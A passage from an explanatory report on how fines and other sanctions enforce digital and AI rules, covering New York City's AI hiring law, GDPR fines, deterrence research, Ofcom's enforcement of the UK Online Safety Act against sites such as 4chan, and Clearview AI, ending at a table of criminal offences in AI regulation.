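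The compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers use the covered tools. If 80% of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used one, 14 published audits would mean a compliance rate of about 7%. If only 10% did, the rate would be about 52%. Nobody knows the true share. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers appear to have held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. Refusing may make financial sense, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth far more than the fine for not publishing the audit.

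New York City's law on AI hiring tools changed some employers' behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had also avoided the tools. The city had not yet brought any enforcement action, so these employers were reacting to the law itself or to the threat of a fine.

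### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law. His office, which audits public agencies, judged the system that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) uses to enforce the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

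DCWP mostly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for compliance staff. As in Colorado, an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to complain, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

The auditors also tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. By RiskTemplate's account, there were only 12 calls, so the percentage is rough, and eight ended up with the state's labor department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

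DCWP had looked for breaches on its own initiative at least once. It reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Some concerned the quality or data of the bias audits, and others concerned the bias auditors' independence or the way companies had posted the results.

These 17 problems were only potential ones, and one company can have several, so it doesn't follow that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The review also covered only employers that had published something, so it could not show how many others should have published an audit and didn't. That is the more serious breach, and Wright and colleagues couldn't measure it either.

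According to DLA Piper, DCWP's staff did not use their workbook of investigative procedures or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether these companies had broken the law, although both were available to them.

### What the city has changed

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. But Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train staff, check whether employers renew their bias audits each year, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

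It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding unreported breaches, or to investigate fully all the potential problems that the state auditors had found. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better routing of complaints does little when hardly anybody complains.

The department's leadership and budget have changed since then. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

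This makes fines under Local Law 144 more likely, but it isn't evidence that employers have changed their behaviour. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said that enforcement would tighten if DCWP carried out the recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it doesn't change the fines for employers.

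DCWP can impose large penalties when it has a clear case. It announced that an employment agency it had sued over illegal fees had to pay $2,266,500 in civil penalties. Job seekers who pay an illegal fee know they paid it and may have a receipt, but those screened out by an algorithm don't know it happened and have no similar record.

### Seven years of GDPR fines

Europe's data protection authorities imposed about €7.1 billion in fines under the GDPR between May 2018 and January 2026, according to DLA Piper's annual survey. More than half of that total came from Ireland, where many US technology companies have their European headquarters. Companies have challenged many of the largest Irish fines in court.

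The total in fines measures how active the authorities were, but it is weak evidence of what companies did afterwards. For example, Ireland's regulator imposed the largest fine, €1.2 billion, on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the US, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. Before the deadline, the EU adopted a new agreement with the US that made such transfers lawful again. Meta could therefore keep sending the data, and we don't know whether the fine would have stopped it.

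Researchers have measured conduct more directly by scanning websites, but most of these studies test the effect of the whole law, not of fines. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling and colleagues) tracked more than 6,500 popular websites across the EU from December 2017 to October 2018. Around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, 73% of the sites that had a privacy policy updated it. By the end, 62% of sites showed a cookie notice, 16 percentage points more than in January. The improvement slowed noticeably after May. The study had no comparison group, but so many changes around a legal deadline are unlikely to be a coincidence.

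Rewriting a privacy policy costs a website little, but reducing tracking can mean giving up revenue. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside technology firms that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and counting visitors. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these firms for EU visitors. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, although sites still used fewer advertising firms, which regulators were watching most closely.

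This looks like what Becker's condition predicts. Website operators expected fines and cut back on tracking, then resumed it when they saw few fines. The first large fine, €50 million against Google, came only in January 2019. But some operators may have removed trackers while they installed a consent banner and then lawfully put them back.

Lukic, Miller and Skiera found a more lasting effect in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Tracking*. They compared 294 publishers, some subject to the GDPR and some outside its reach, until the end of 2019. Tracking grew in both groups but grew less under the GDPR, which left its publishers with about four fewer trackers each, or roughly 15% fewer, than they would otherwise have had. However, the law had little effect on advertising trackers, the kind for which Johnson and colleagues found the most durable change. The two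 studies used different websites and measures, so the evidence that regulators' attention made the difference is weak.

More recent scans suggest that many sites still ignore the rules after years of fines. For their 2024 paper *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula and colleagues used software to test 97,000 websites popular in the EU, clicking through each cookie notice and comparing the choices made with the cookies the site then set. Among sites that let visitors reject cookies, 65% probably kept collecting data from people who had refused. The study doesn't show how much worse compliance would be without fines, but it does show that billions in fines on a few large companies have not made the rest comply.

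Fined companies sometimes change their behaviour. At the end of 2021 France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It gave each company three months to correct this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In April 2022 Google began adding a "Reject all" button across Europe. The fine came with an order, a deadline and a threat of more penalties, so it may not have caused the change. Google's correction did not extend to all its consent practices. In September 2025 the same authority fined it another €325 million, partly over how it obtained consent to advertising cookies from people creating an account.

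*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, by Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, comes closer to separating the effect of a fine from the effect of the chance of facing it. It examines the privacy policies of a large sample of German firms. The GDPR requires these policies to disclose certain facts and to be easy to understand. An official can check disclosure against a list, but has to read and judge a policy to decide whether it is clear. After 2018, firms disclosed more, but their policies became no easier to read. Firms whose regional data protection authority had a larger budget did better on readability, but the budget made no difference to disclosure.

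German firms all face the same maximum fine, so differences in the maximum can't explain this result. Regions with well-funded authorities may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the theory well because more staff made a difference for the duty that takes staff time to check.

### Share prices are a different question

Some research on GDPR fines looks at share prices instead of conduct. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, by Ford and colleagues, is an event study of 25 fines. It compares each company's share price after the announcement with the price expected without it, and finds an average fall of about 1% over the following three days. For most of the companies, the lost market value was much larger than the fine.

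The fall in share prices suggests that a fine can cost a company more than its face value, which should make it a better deterrent. But 25 fines is a small sample, and a falling share price doesn't show that anyone at the company changed anything. The price may fall because investors expect compliance to reduce profits, or because they have learned that the company is badly run.

A company's share price can rise on news of a fine. Facebook's shares gained almost 2% on the day in July 2019 when news broke that the FTC had agreed to a $5 billion penalty, apparently because investors were relieved to have the matter settled. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of failing to comply fully with the order that came with the penalty.

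Market losses may also add least to a fine's deterrent effect when a firm harms people other than its customers or investors. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, by Armour, Mayer and Polo, found that when UK financial firms were fined for wronging their customers or investors, the damage to their reputation cost shareholders nearly nine times as much as the fine. When the victims were outsiders, shareholders lost nothing beyond the fine. Rejected job applicants are outsiders in this sense, so an employer with a biased hiring tool might lose few sales and little market value.

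### Paper mills and day-care centres

Two well-known studies from outside digital law seem to contradict each other. Shimshack and Ward found that a fine on one plant improved compliance across a whole US state. In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, a small fine made people break a rule more often.

Shimshack and Ward studied pulp and paper mills, which face limits on how much waste they can release into rivers. Almost all of the two-thirds fall in violations described earlier came from the regulator's reputation, as mills became more careful after the regulator had fined others. A study of only the fined mills would have missed most of the benefit.

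The mills were already reporting their discharges to the regulator every month, so they knew it would probably find out about a violation, but they didn't know whether it would act until it fined a neighbouring mill. Fining one employer over its hiring algorithm would also show that the city was serious about enforcement, but other employers could still reasonably think that nobody would notice their violations.

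A fine can influence other companies only if they hear about it. The US workplace safety agency issues a press release when a penalty exceeds a set amount, which let the economist Matthew Johnson compare the effects of penalties just above and just below that amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), he estimated that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Most companies try to avoid this kind of publicity, and a press release costs a regulator almost nothing.

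For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late pick-ups for 20 weeks at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents were late. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels, a little under $3, each time a parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four made no change.

Late pick-ups at the six centres rose over the next few weeks to about twice their earlier level, and stayed there even after the centres removed the fine towards the end of the study. Lateness hardly changed at the other four centres.

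Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. The first is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. The second is that before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have worried that the centre would refuse to keep their child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was $3.

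The second explanation is more troubling for regulators, because it applies even to companies that feel no guilt. A company that has never faced enforcement may expect a severe penalty. If its first penalty is $375, the standard amount for a first violation in New York City, it learns that enforcement is milder than it feared. A regulator can avoid this by making clear that the next penalty will be much larger.

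The experiment involved parents and teachers who knew each other, at ten centres in one city, so its numbers don't apply to corporate legal departments. It does show that introducing a fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage.

### When a fine acts as a price

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which is paid for doing something permitted, such as parking in a paid space, from a sanction, which is imposed for doing something forbidden. People who face a price do as much of the activity as they think is worth the money, while people who face a sanction mostly try to obey the rule.

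A fine acts as a price when a company can predict it, afford it, and carry on as before after paying. New York's daily fine meets some of these conditions. At $1,500 a day, using an unaudited tool costs about $45,000 a month in fines, and a company that hires thousands of people a year might save more than that by using it. The company might even regard the fine as a fee for keeping a bad audit private if publishing it would invite lawsuits.

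Charging a price for harm is sometimes acceptable. Economists often recommend charging factories for each ton of pollution, because those that can cut pollution cheaply will do so and the others will pay for the damage. This works if the charge reflects the harm and the factory pays for every ton. Charging a price makes little sense, though, for rules that society wants everyone to follow, such as a ban on racial discrimination in hiring.

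The higher steps of an enforcement ladder keep companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business, because they remove the option to pay and continue. In New York City, a court order does this. An employer that ignored one would be defying a judge, which has more serious consequences than a daily fine and can't be budgeted for. GDPR authorities can likewise ban a company from processing data. Fines that rise steeply with each repeat violation also help, although a company can still pay them and continue if they are capped at $1,500.

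### More certain fines or larger ones

Under Becker's condition, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect as doubling its size. Legislators often prefer the larger fine because writing it into a statute costs nothing, while raising the chance of a fine means paying for inspectors. But the chance of a fine is the product of several chances: that someone notices the breach, that the report reaches the regulator, that the regulator recognizes the breach, and that it imposes the fine. If any of these is close to zero, a larger fine has little effect.

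The state auditors' figures for New York City illustrate this. If an applicant always complains by telephone (a generous assumption), a quarter of calls reach DCWP, and its staff recognize one problem in 17, the chance of a fine is about 1.5%. Even with the maximum fine of $547,500 and no other obstacles, the expected fine is only about $8,000, compared with the $100,000 a year the employer saves by skipping a safeguard.

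| Change | Expected fine per year |
|---|---|
| None | $8,000 |
| Maximum fine doubled | $16,000 |
| Every call reaches DCWP | $32,000 |
| DCWP recognizes every problem that reaches it | $137,000 |

Only the last change makes it cheaper to comply, and it doesn't require amending the law. Without better enforcement, the maximum fine would have to rise to about $6.8 million to have the same effect. These figures are crude because they come from 12 calls and 17 potential problems, and because the auditors reviewed published audits, not missing ones. But the real chance is probably even lower, since the calculation assumes that everyone complains.

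The wider evidence also suggests that the likelihood of being caught matters more than the size of the fine. Paper mills that already expected the regulator to detect violations responded strongly to an ordinary fine. In the air pollution simulations by Blundell and colleagues, doubling the highest fines had very little effect. The clearest evidence comes from taxes. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) reports a large Danish experiment in which the tax authority audited randomly chosen people. Those audited had hardly ever understated income that an employer or bank had also reported, but had often understated income that only they knew about. Letters telling people they would definitely be audited had a larger effect than letters telling them they had a 50% chance of an audit.

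The case for making detection more certain is fairly strong for pollution and taxes. It is weaker for digital rules because it rests on the German privacy policies, the temporary fall in tracking and the failures in New York City, none of which was an experiment. No researcher has randomly varied the size of fines or the chance of detection under a privacy or AI law. Studies of real fines also have trouble separating the effects of the two, because regulators tend to investigate hardest where fines are largest.

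A fine that is too small won't deter violations, even if every violator is certain to be fined. The day-care centres caught every late parent, and lateness still doubled. In the example above, an employer certain to receive a single $500 fine would pay it and keep the other $99,500. A fine also deters a company only if the company expects to have to pay it, and some websites that Ofcom has fined under the UK's Online Safety Act haven't paid.

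A legislature should therefore first set the fine clearly above what a company gains from the breach, and then focus on detection. The maximum GDPR fine already exceeds that level for many large companies, so doubling the 4% cap would probably change less than hiring more investigators. For Local Law 144, the cheapest improvement might be a public register where every employer that screens applicants with software must name its tools and explain why the law does or doesn't cover them. An official could then find a missing audit in minutes, much as a water regulator finds a violation in a mill's monthly report.

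## A full ladder in use: the UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act gives the regulator, Ofcom, almost every step of an enforcement ladder, and Ofcom has used most of them. Since March 2025 search engines and services that let users share content have had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. Since July 2025 those that allow pornography have also needed age assurance, which verifies or estimates whether a visitor is an adult. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

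Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies under the Act, according to Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026). The internet lawyer Smith points out in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that ministers can extend the Act to AI services that generate illegal content.

| Step | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Informal supervision | Nine small sites with violent or suicide content | Two added age checks and seven blocked the UK |
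| Information request | Meta, TikTok and X | The companies sued Ofcom and lost |
| Investigation | Xgroovy, a porn site | It added age checks and blocked the UK |
| Provisional decision | Kick, which runs a porn site | It added age checks |
| Fine with daily penalty | 4chan, a US discussion board | It changed nothing and paid nothing |
| Business disruption measure | A suicide forum | Ofcom prepared a court application, then said it could go no further |

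### Informal supervision

Ofcom usually begins with informal contact or a warning letter. In 2024 it set up a team for small sites that pose serious risks. On 28 August 2026, Ofcom credited this team with changes at nine sites, all without a formal investigation (*UK children protected from more high-risk sites*). Two sites that host graphic violence added age checks. Five similar sites and two that host suicide content blocked visitors from the UK.

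This kind of block, called a geoblock, turns away visitors whose internet addresses are in the UK. Ofcom accepts it as an alternative to safety measures. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

Ofcom also got results from large companies by threatening to escalate. It believed Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had not described its risks accurately in an assessment of illegal content. Ofcom had grounds for enforcement but first gave Snap a final chance to address its concerns. X promised to protect UK users better from hate and terrorist content. After Ofcom wrote publicly to the services that children use most, Snap, Meta and Roblox promised new measures against grooming. Ofcom later opened an investigation into TikTok.

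Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to settle early in this way when they believed a regulator would escalate. Ofcom is still monitoring whether these companies keep their promises, and it accepts that persuasion works only on companies willing to engage. Outsiders can't check most of this work because UK law limits what Ofcom may reveal about individual companies.

Ofcom doesn't always start with persuasion. In January 2026, it opened a formal investigation into X soon after people began using the company's Grok chatbot to make sexualised images.

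### Requests for information

An information request is the first step that a company can't lawfully ignore. In February 2026 Ofcom demanded detailed figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court, arguing among other things that Ofcom had exceeded its powers and had made up its mind in advance, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). They lost in October, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reported. A court challenge can therefore make even a request for data take most of a year.

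Smaller companies abroad have often not replied to Ofcom. Most of its fines for this have been between £20,000 and £100,000, and some failures to reply are also criminal offences under the Act. Ofcom can easily prove such a breach because it knows whether it has received a reply.

When services don't answer Ofcom's questions, later steps are harder. 4chan didn't tell Ofcom its worldwide revenue, which sets the maximum fine, and Ofcom had to estimate its audience from other sources. According to Slaughter and May, the estimate was hundreds of thousands of UK users a month, compared with 855 for the file-sharing service Im.ge. Ofcom still fined each service £20,000 for not answering. It took into account that child protection organisations had found sexual abuse material on Im.ge.

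### Investigations and provisional decisions

If an investigation supports Ofcom's suspicions, Ofcom sends the company a provisional decision and invites it to reply. It gave 4chan 10 working days to respond and Xgroovy 20. Its final decision can combine a fine, a compliance order and a daily penalty.

Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Xgroovy[dot]com's compliance* (2025) describes a case that took almost a year. Ofcom opened it in September 2025, reached a provisional decision in June 2026 and that September fined the provider £700,000 for missing age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. According to MLex's *Porn site operator fined £730,000 by UK regulator over age checks* (2026), Ofcom found that the site had lacked effective checks only between July and November 2025, and the site later added checks and blocked UK addresses. So for most of the investigation,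 Ofcom was deciding how to punish an age-check breach that had apparently ended.

Ofcom has never publicly named a company behind Xgroovy. It sent its first information request in September 2025 and sent it again six months later, after the site supplied new contact details. The site's operator still didn't answer. Ofcom also named no company when it fined the porn site Fapello £630,000. It may know more than it publishes, but a regulator that can't identify a site's owner can't take anyone to court over an unpaid fine.

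Kick Online Entertainment added age checks to its porn site after receiving a provisional decision. Ofcom still fined it £800,000 for the earlier breach and £30,000 over an information request. Ofcom fined a second porn company, 8579 LLC, £1.35 million for missing age checks. One of that company's sites still had no effective checks when Ofcom reached its final decision. Inforrm, a media law blog, links the larger fine partly to the continuing breach, though 8579 LLC's case also covered more sites.

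Two other sites apparently passed from 8579 LLC to another company, Reply Buzzer, before the provisional decision. Ofcom made no final findings about those sites and opened a new investigation into Reply Buzzer. A change of ownership can therefore set enforcement back several steps.

### What companies did about their fines

| Provider | Total fixed fines | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Kick | £830,000 | Added age checks after the provisional decision |
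| Xgroovy | £730,000 | Added age checks and blocked the UK |
| Youngtek | £600,000 | Added age checks months before the fine |
| Fapello | £630,000 | Blocked the UK during enforcement |
| Itai Tech | £55,000 | Blocked the UK and paid |
| 4chan | £540,000 | Refused to comply or pay |

Itai Tech ran an AI tool for making fake nude images. It blocked UK users soon after Ofcom opened an investigation, and Ofcom fined it £50,000 for lacking age checks and £5,000 over an information request. Slaughter and May attribute the low fine largely to Itai Tech's cooperation, and note that Ofcom treated the lack of cooperation from 4chan and another company, AVS, as an aggravating factor. Under Scholz's model, regulators should treat cooperative firms more leniently than defiant ones, as Ofcom did here, but the difference matters only to firms that expect to pay.

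Ofcom has confirmed that one other provider has paid but has not named it. It is probably First Time Videos, a porn company that Ofcom fined £80,000 in June 2026. That fine and Itai Tech's add up to exactly the £135,000 Ofcom has collected.

Ofcom fined AVS, which runs several porn sites, £1 million in December 2025. AVS responded to the fine and had new age checks on every site under investigation by 17 December, Ofcom's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025) reported. The new checks suggest that AVS knew about the case by then. The BBC had asked whether it did, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million*, because the company's address in Belize appeared to be one that many companies share without having offices there.

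### 4chan, from £20,000 to £540,000

Ofcom used most of the ladder's steps against 4chan. In April 2025 it asked for the site's written assessment of the risk from illegal content, received no reply, and opened an investigation in June. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records the fines that followed.

| Date | Breach | Fixed fine | Daily penalty |
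|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ignored two information requests | £20,000 | £100 |
| March 2026 | No effective age checks | £450,000 | £500 |
| March 2026 | No adequate risk assessment | £50,000 | £200 |
| March 2026 | Missing terms of service on illegal content | £20,000 | £100 |

Each daily penalty could run for at most 60 days, so together they could add only £54,000. After that, continuing the breaches added nothing to what 4chan owed. The fines in March were larger partly because they punished different and more serious breaches, although Ofcom also counted 4chan's refusal to cooperate against it.

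None of this changed 4chan's behaviour. When Ofcom renewed its demand for payment in July 2026, the company's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

### The last step and a suicide forum

*OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* (2024), the part of the Act on enforcement, contains two kinds of business disruption measure. A service restriction order requires firms such as payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a site. An access restriction order requires internet providers and similar firms to block it. Ofcom can seek an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would probably be insufficient. The court must be satisfied that the grounds exist, and Ofcom must name the firms the order would bind and say what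 they must do.

Ofcom spent more than a year moving towards this step against a suicide forum. It began investigating the forum in April 2025, and the forum blocked UK visitors that July. At first the forum's landing page told them how to get around the block. The forum removed those instructions after Ofcom objected, but in November the charity Samaritans found a copy of the forum at another web address, open to anyone in the UK.

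In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider of an online suicide discussion forum £950,000. Registered UK users could still get in without a VPN, so Ofcom also gave the provider until 28 May to comply and began preparing an application for business disruption measures, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties* (2025). In July, Ofcom said it couldn't take further legal action because the forum was now blocking most UK users, Bennett reported in *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock* (2026). People with a VPN could still reach it.

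The threat of a court order may have closed the remaining gap, although the forum's earlier blocks had failed more than once. But 13 months passed between the start of the investigation and the fine, even though the possible harm from the site was death. Ofcom can ask for an interim order before it finishes an investigation, but it needs almost as much evidence as for a full order, so this emergency power is slow to use.

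### High compliance and low collection

Ofcom (2026) reported in its March bulletin that 77 of the 100 most popular pornography services had age assurance at the end of January 2026, and another 7 had blocked UK users. The remaining 16 had done neither.

In a letter dated 6 October to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety reported 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Only two providers had paid, and Ofcom had collected about 2% of the money.

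The two records cover different companies. Most of the top 100 sites have never been fined. Ofcom fines the companies that refuse to comply, which are also the least likely to pay. Griffiths says early enforcement concentrated on smaller, risky services, the vast majority based overseas. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more often because they usually have UK property that Ofcom can pursue.

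The Act also gives a company a reason to comply with its duties but not pay its fine. Suppose a foreign porn site earns money from British visitors. If it ignores its duty to check ages, a court may cut off its payments or block it. Once it adds the checks, it no longer faces that threat, because Ofcom can't get such a court order over an unpaid fine alone. The cheapest course for the site is then to wait until Ofcom acts, add the checks, and leave the fine unpaid.

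For such a company, an uncollectable fine works much like the right to cure in Texas. The threat of losing the British market can still lead to high compliance eventually, but it does little to make companies comply from the start.

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October 2026 that four of the sites with unpaid fines had blocked the UK and three were still running unchanged, according to a report reproduced in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026). Ofcom had earlier refused to release even total figures for unpaid overseas fines, saying the law forbade it (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). The October figures let other foreign sites see how rarely these fines are paid.

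No one knows how much of the compliance was due to Ofcom's enforcement, because there is no comparison group. All sites that host user-uploaded pornography came under the age-check duty on the same day. France and many US states also require age checks, so large porn companies had other reasons to build them. Ofcom chose its first targets by number of users, so comparing fined sites with the rest would be misleading. Ofcom would learn more by comparing sites that were just large enough for its first round with sites just too small for it.

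Youngtek ended its breach in September 2025, eight months before its fine, according to Ofcom (2026). The fine can't have caused that change, although fear of one might have.

The top 100 also leave out the smaller sites that visitors may move to when a large site asks for proof of age. In Ofcom's research on search engines and AI search tools, 20.3% of searches for pornography and 29.8% of searches for gore returned links to sites with no apparent age checks or UK block, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom tested the versions that software developers use, so children may see different results.

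### Why a fine stops at the border

If a company has property in the UK and doesn't pay a fine, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs to seize the property. If the company has nothing in the UK, Ofcom has to find out who runs it and where its assets are, often with the help of foreign police or private investigators. It must then persuade a court in the country where the assets are to recognise the British judgment. Griffiths reports that some companies have deliberately registered in places where the company register reveals little.

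4chan's fixed fines rose 27-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, but the increase hardly matters to the company because it doesn't expect anyone to collect the fines.

A federal judge in Washington dismissed 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, quotes parts of the opinion that are nevertheless bad for Ofcom. Because 4chan says it has no presence abroad, Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment through American courts. These courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they don't have to enforce foreign penalties at all. The judge did not decide whether Ofcom's fines violate the Constitution. Dawes has accepted that if foreign courts prevent enforcement, Ofcom will at some point be unable to recover the money.

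Regulators could probably collect fines from most leading AI developers, which have offices and business customers in Britain and Europe. Collecting from the maker of a small "nudify" app, or from a group that publishes AI models anonymously, would be much harder, as it is with 4chan.

### What Ofcom wants to change

Griffiths suggested five changes to the committee, most of them meant to make the last step easier to use:

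- Ofcom could seek a disruption order against a site that is no longer in breach but could easily return, such as one that has blocked the UK.
- It could seek an order solely because a company hasn't paid a fine.
- It could get an interim order if it had grounds to suspect a breach and the case was urgent. At present it must show that a breach is likely.
- A single order could extend to copies of a site at new addresses, without another court hearing.
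- In urgent cases, Ofcom could itself order a company to act temporarily, without going to court.

The first and fourth changes would have helped with the suicide forum, which had an unreliable block and appeared at a second address. The second change would remove the incentive to comply without paying the fine, at least for companies that want British customers. A site that has already blocked the UK has much less to lose from an order.

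These changes might make little difference to 4chan. It was still in breach in spring 2026, and Ofcom could have sought an order under the existing law. Byrne also says 4chan has already accepted the possibility of a UK block.

### Lawful speech and American sites

A block cuts British users off from everything on a site, including lawful conversations. A judge examines the case before ordering a block, but nobody considers the users when a company blocks the UK to avoid Ofcom. This matters little for a site devoted to graphic violence, but more for a general discussion board where only some of the material is illegal or unsuitable for children.

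Small, harmless sites may also shut down. The government estimated that 80% of the 25,000 UK providers under the Act have fewer than ten employees, and some are forums run by volunteers. Smith reports complaints that the Act discourages such forums and leads larger platforms to remove too much content. He argues that users as well as companies must be able to predict what the law requires, since users lose freedom of expression when a platform removes lawful posts to protect itself.

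Campaigners for stricter enforcement complain that Ofcom is too slow and cautious. Smith replies that much of the delay comes from safeguards that any regulator with such broad powers needs, like consultation and the right to respond. By that reasoning, Ofcom's proposal to block sites over unpaid fines is the hardest to justify. It would let a court cut users off from a site over its owner's debt, even if the site now obeys the safety rules. Stopping the site's British income first would pressure the owner with less harm to users.

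Byrne regards the fines on American sites as foreign censorship. He says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. Ofcom answers in *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026) that companies serving people in the UK must follow UK law, and that the Act doesn't require them to restrict what people elsewhere can see.

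Two bills in the US Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the legal immunity that normally protects foreign governments in such disputes. Americans who receive orders from a regulator like Ofcom could then sue it in federal court. When Ofcom imposes a fine it can't collect, it now loses only the effort involved, but under either bill it could also be sued.

### Clearview AI and the limits of blocking

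European data protection authorities have the same problem with Clearview AI, an American company that has collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a face recognition tool for police forces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't obeyed its order. The Netherlands fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, with further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the company continued. Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, saying it had no offices or customers in the EU.

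The UK's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, then spent more than three years litigating whether UK law applied to a company that served only foreign law enforcement.

Even Ofcom's strongest power, the business disruption measure, would achieve little against Clearview. Such a measure hurts companies that want British visitors or revenue. Clearview needs neither visitors nor revenue from Europe, because it can copy Europeans' photographs from public websites and sell its service in the US. If a European regulator blocked Clearview's website, the company could still copy those photographs.

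The company's managers may be easier to reach, because they might want to travel. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in 2024, it said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The managers could face prison if prosecutors take up the case and a court convicts them, and noyb said the risk would be greatest if they came to Europe.

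## How criminal liability is written into digital and AI rules

Legislators write crimes into digital rules in two ways. A disobedience offence punishes a company or manager for defying a regulator, so it is the last step in an escalating series of enforcement measures. A conduct offence punishes the harmful act itself, and a prosecutor can bring a case without an earlier warning or order. In the UK, the Online Safety Act relies mainly on disobedience offences, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April 2026, added offences of both types. Outside the UK, several of the most severe measures are still bills or proposals.

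| Offence | Type | Status | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an Ofcom information request | Disobedience | UK law, in force | None, fine only |
| Giving Ofcom false information | Disobedience | UK law, in force | 2 years |
| Defying certain Ofcom decisions | Disobedience | UK law, in force | 2 years |
| Refusing to correct a breach, with serious results | Disobedience | Chinese law, in force | 3 years |
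| Making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | Conduct | UK law, in force | 3 years |
| Making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Conduct | UK law, not yet in force in August 2026 | 5 years |
| Supplying a chatbot that produces certain harmful content | Conduct | Rejected by the UK Commons | 5 years |
| Breaking a ban on superintelligence | Conduct | US bill announced in September 2026 | 20 years |
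| Supplying an AI system that takes part in a crime | Conduct | Proposal by Florida's attorney general | None mentioned |
| Failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system | Conduct | Proposal by a researcher | None, companies only |

### The mental element

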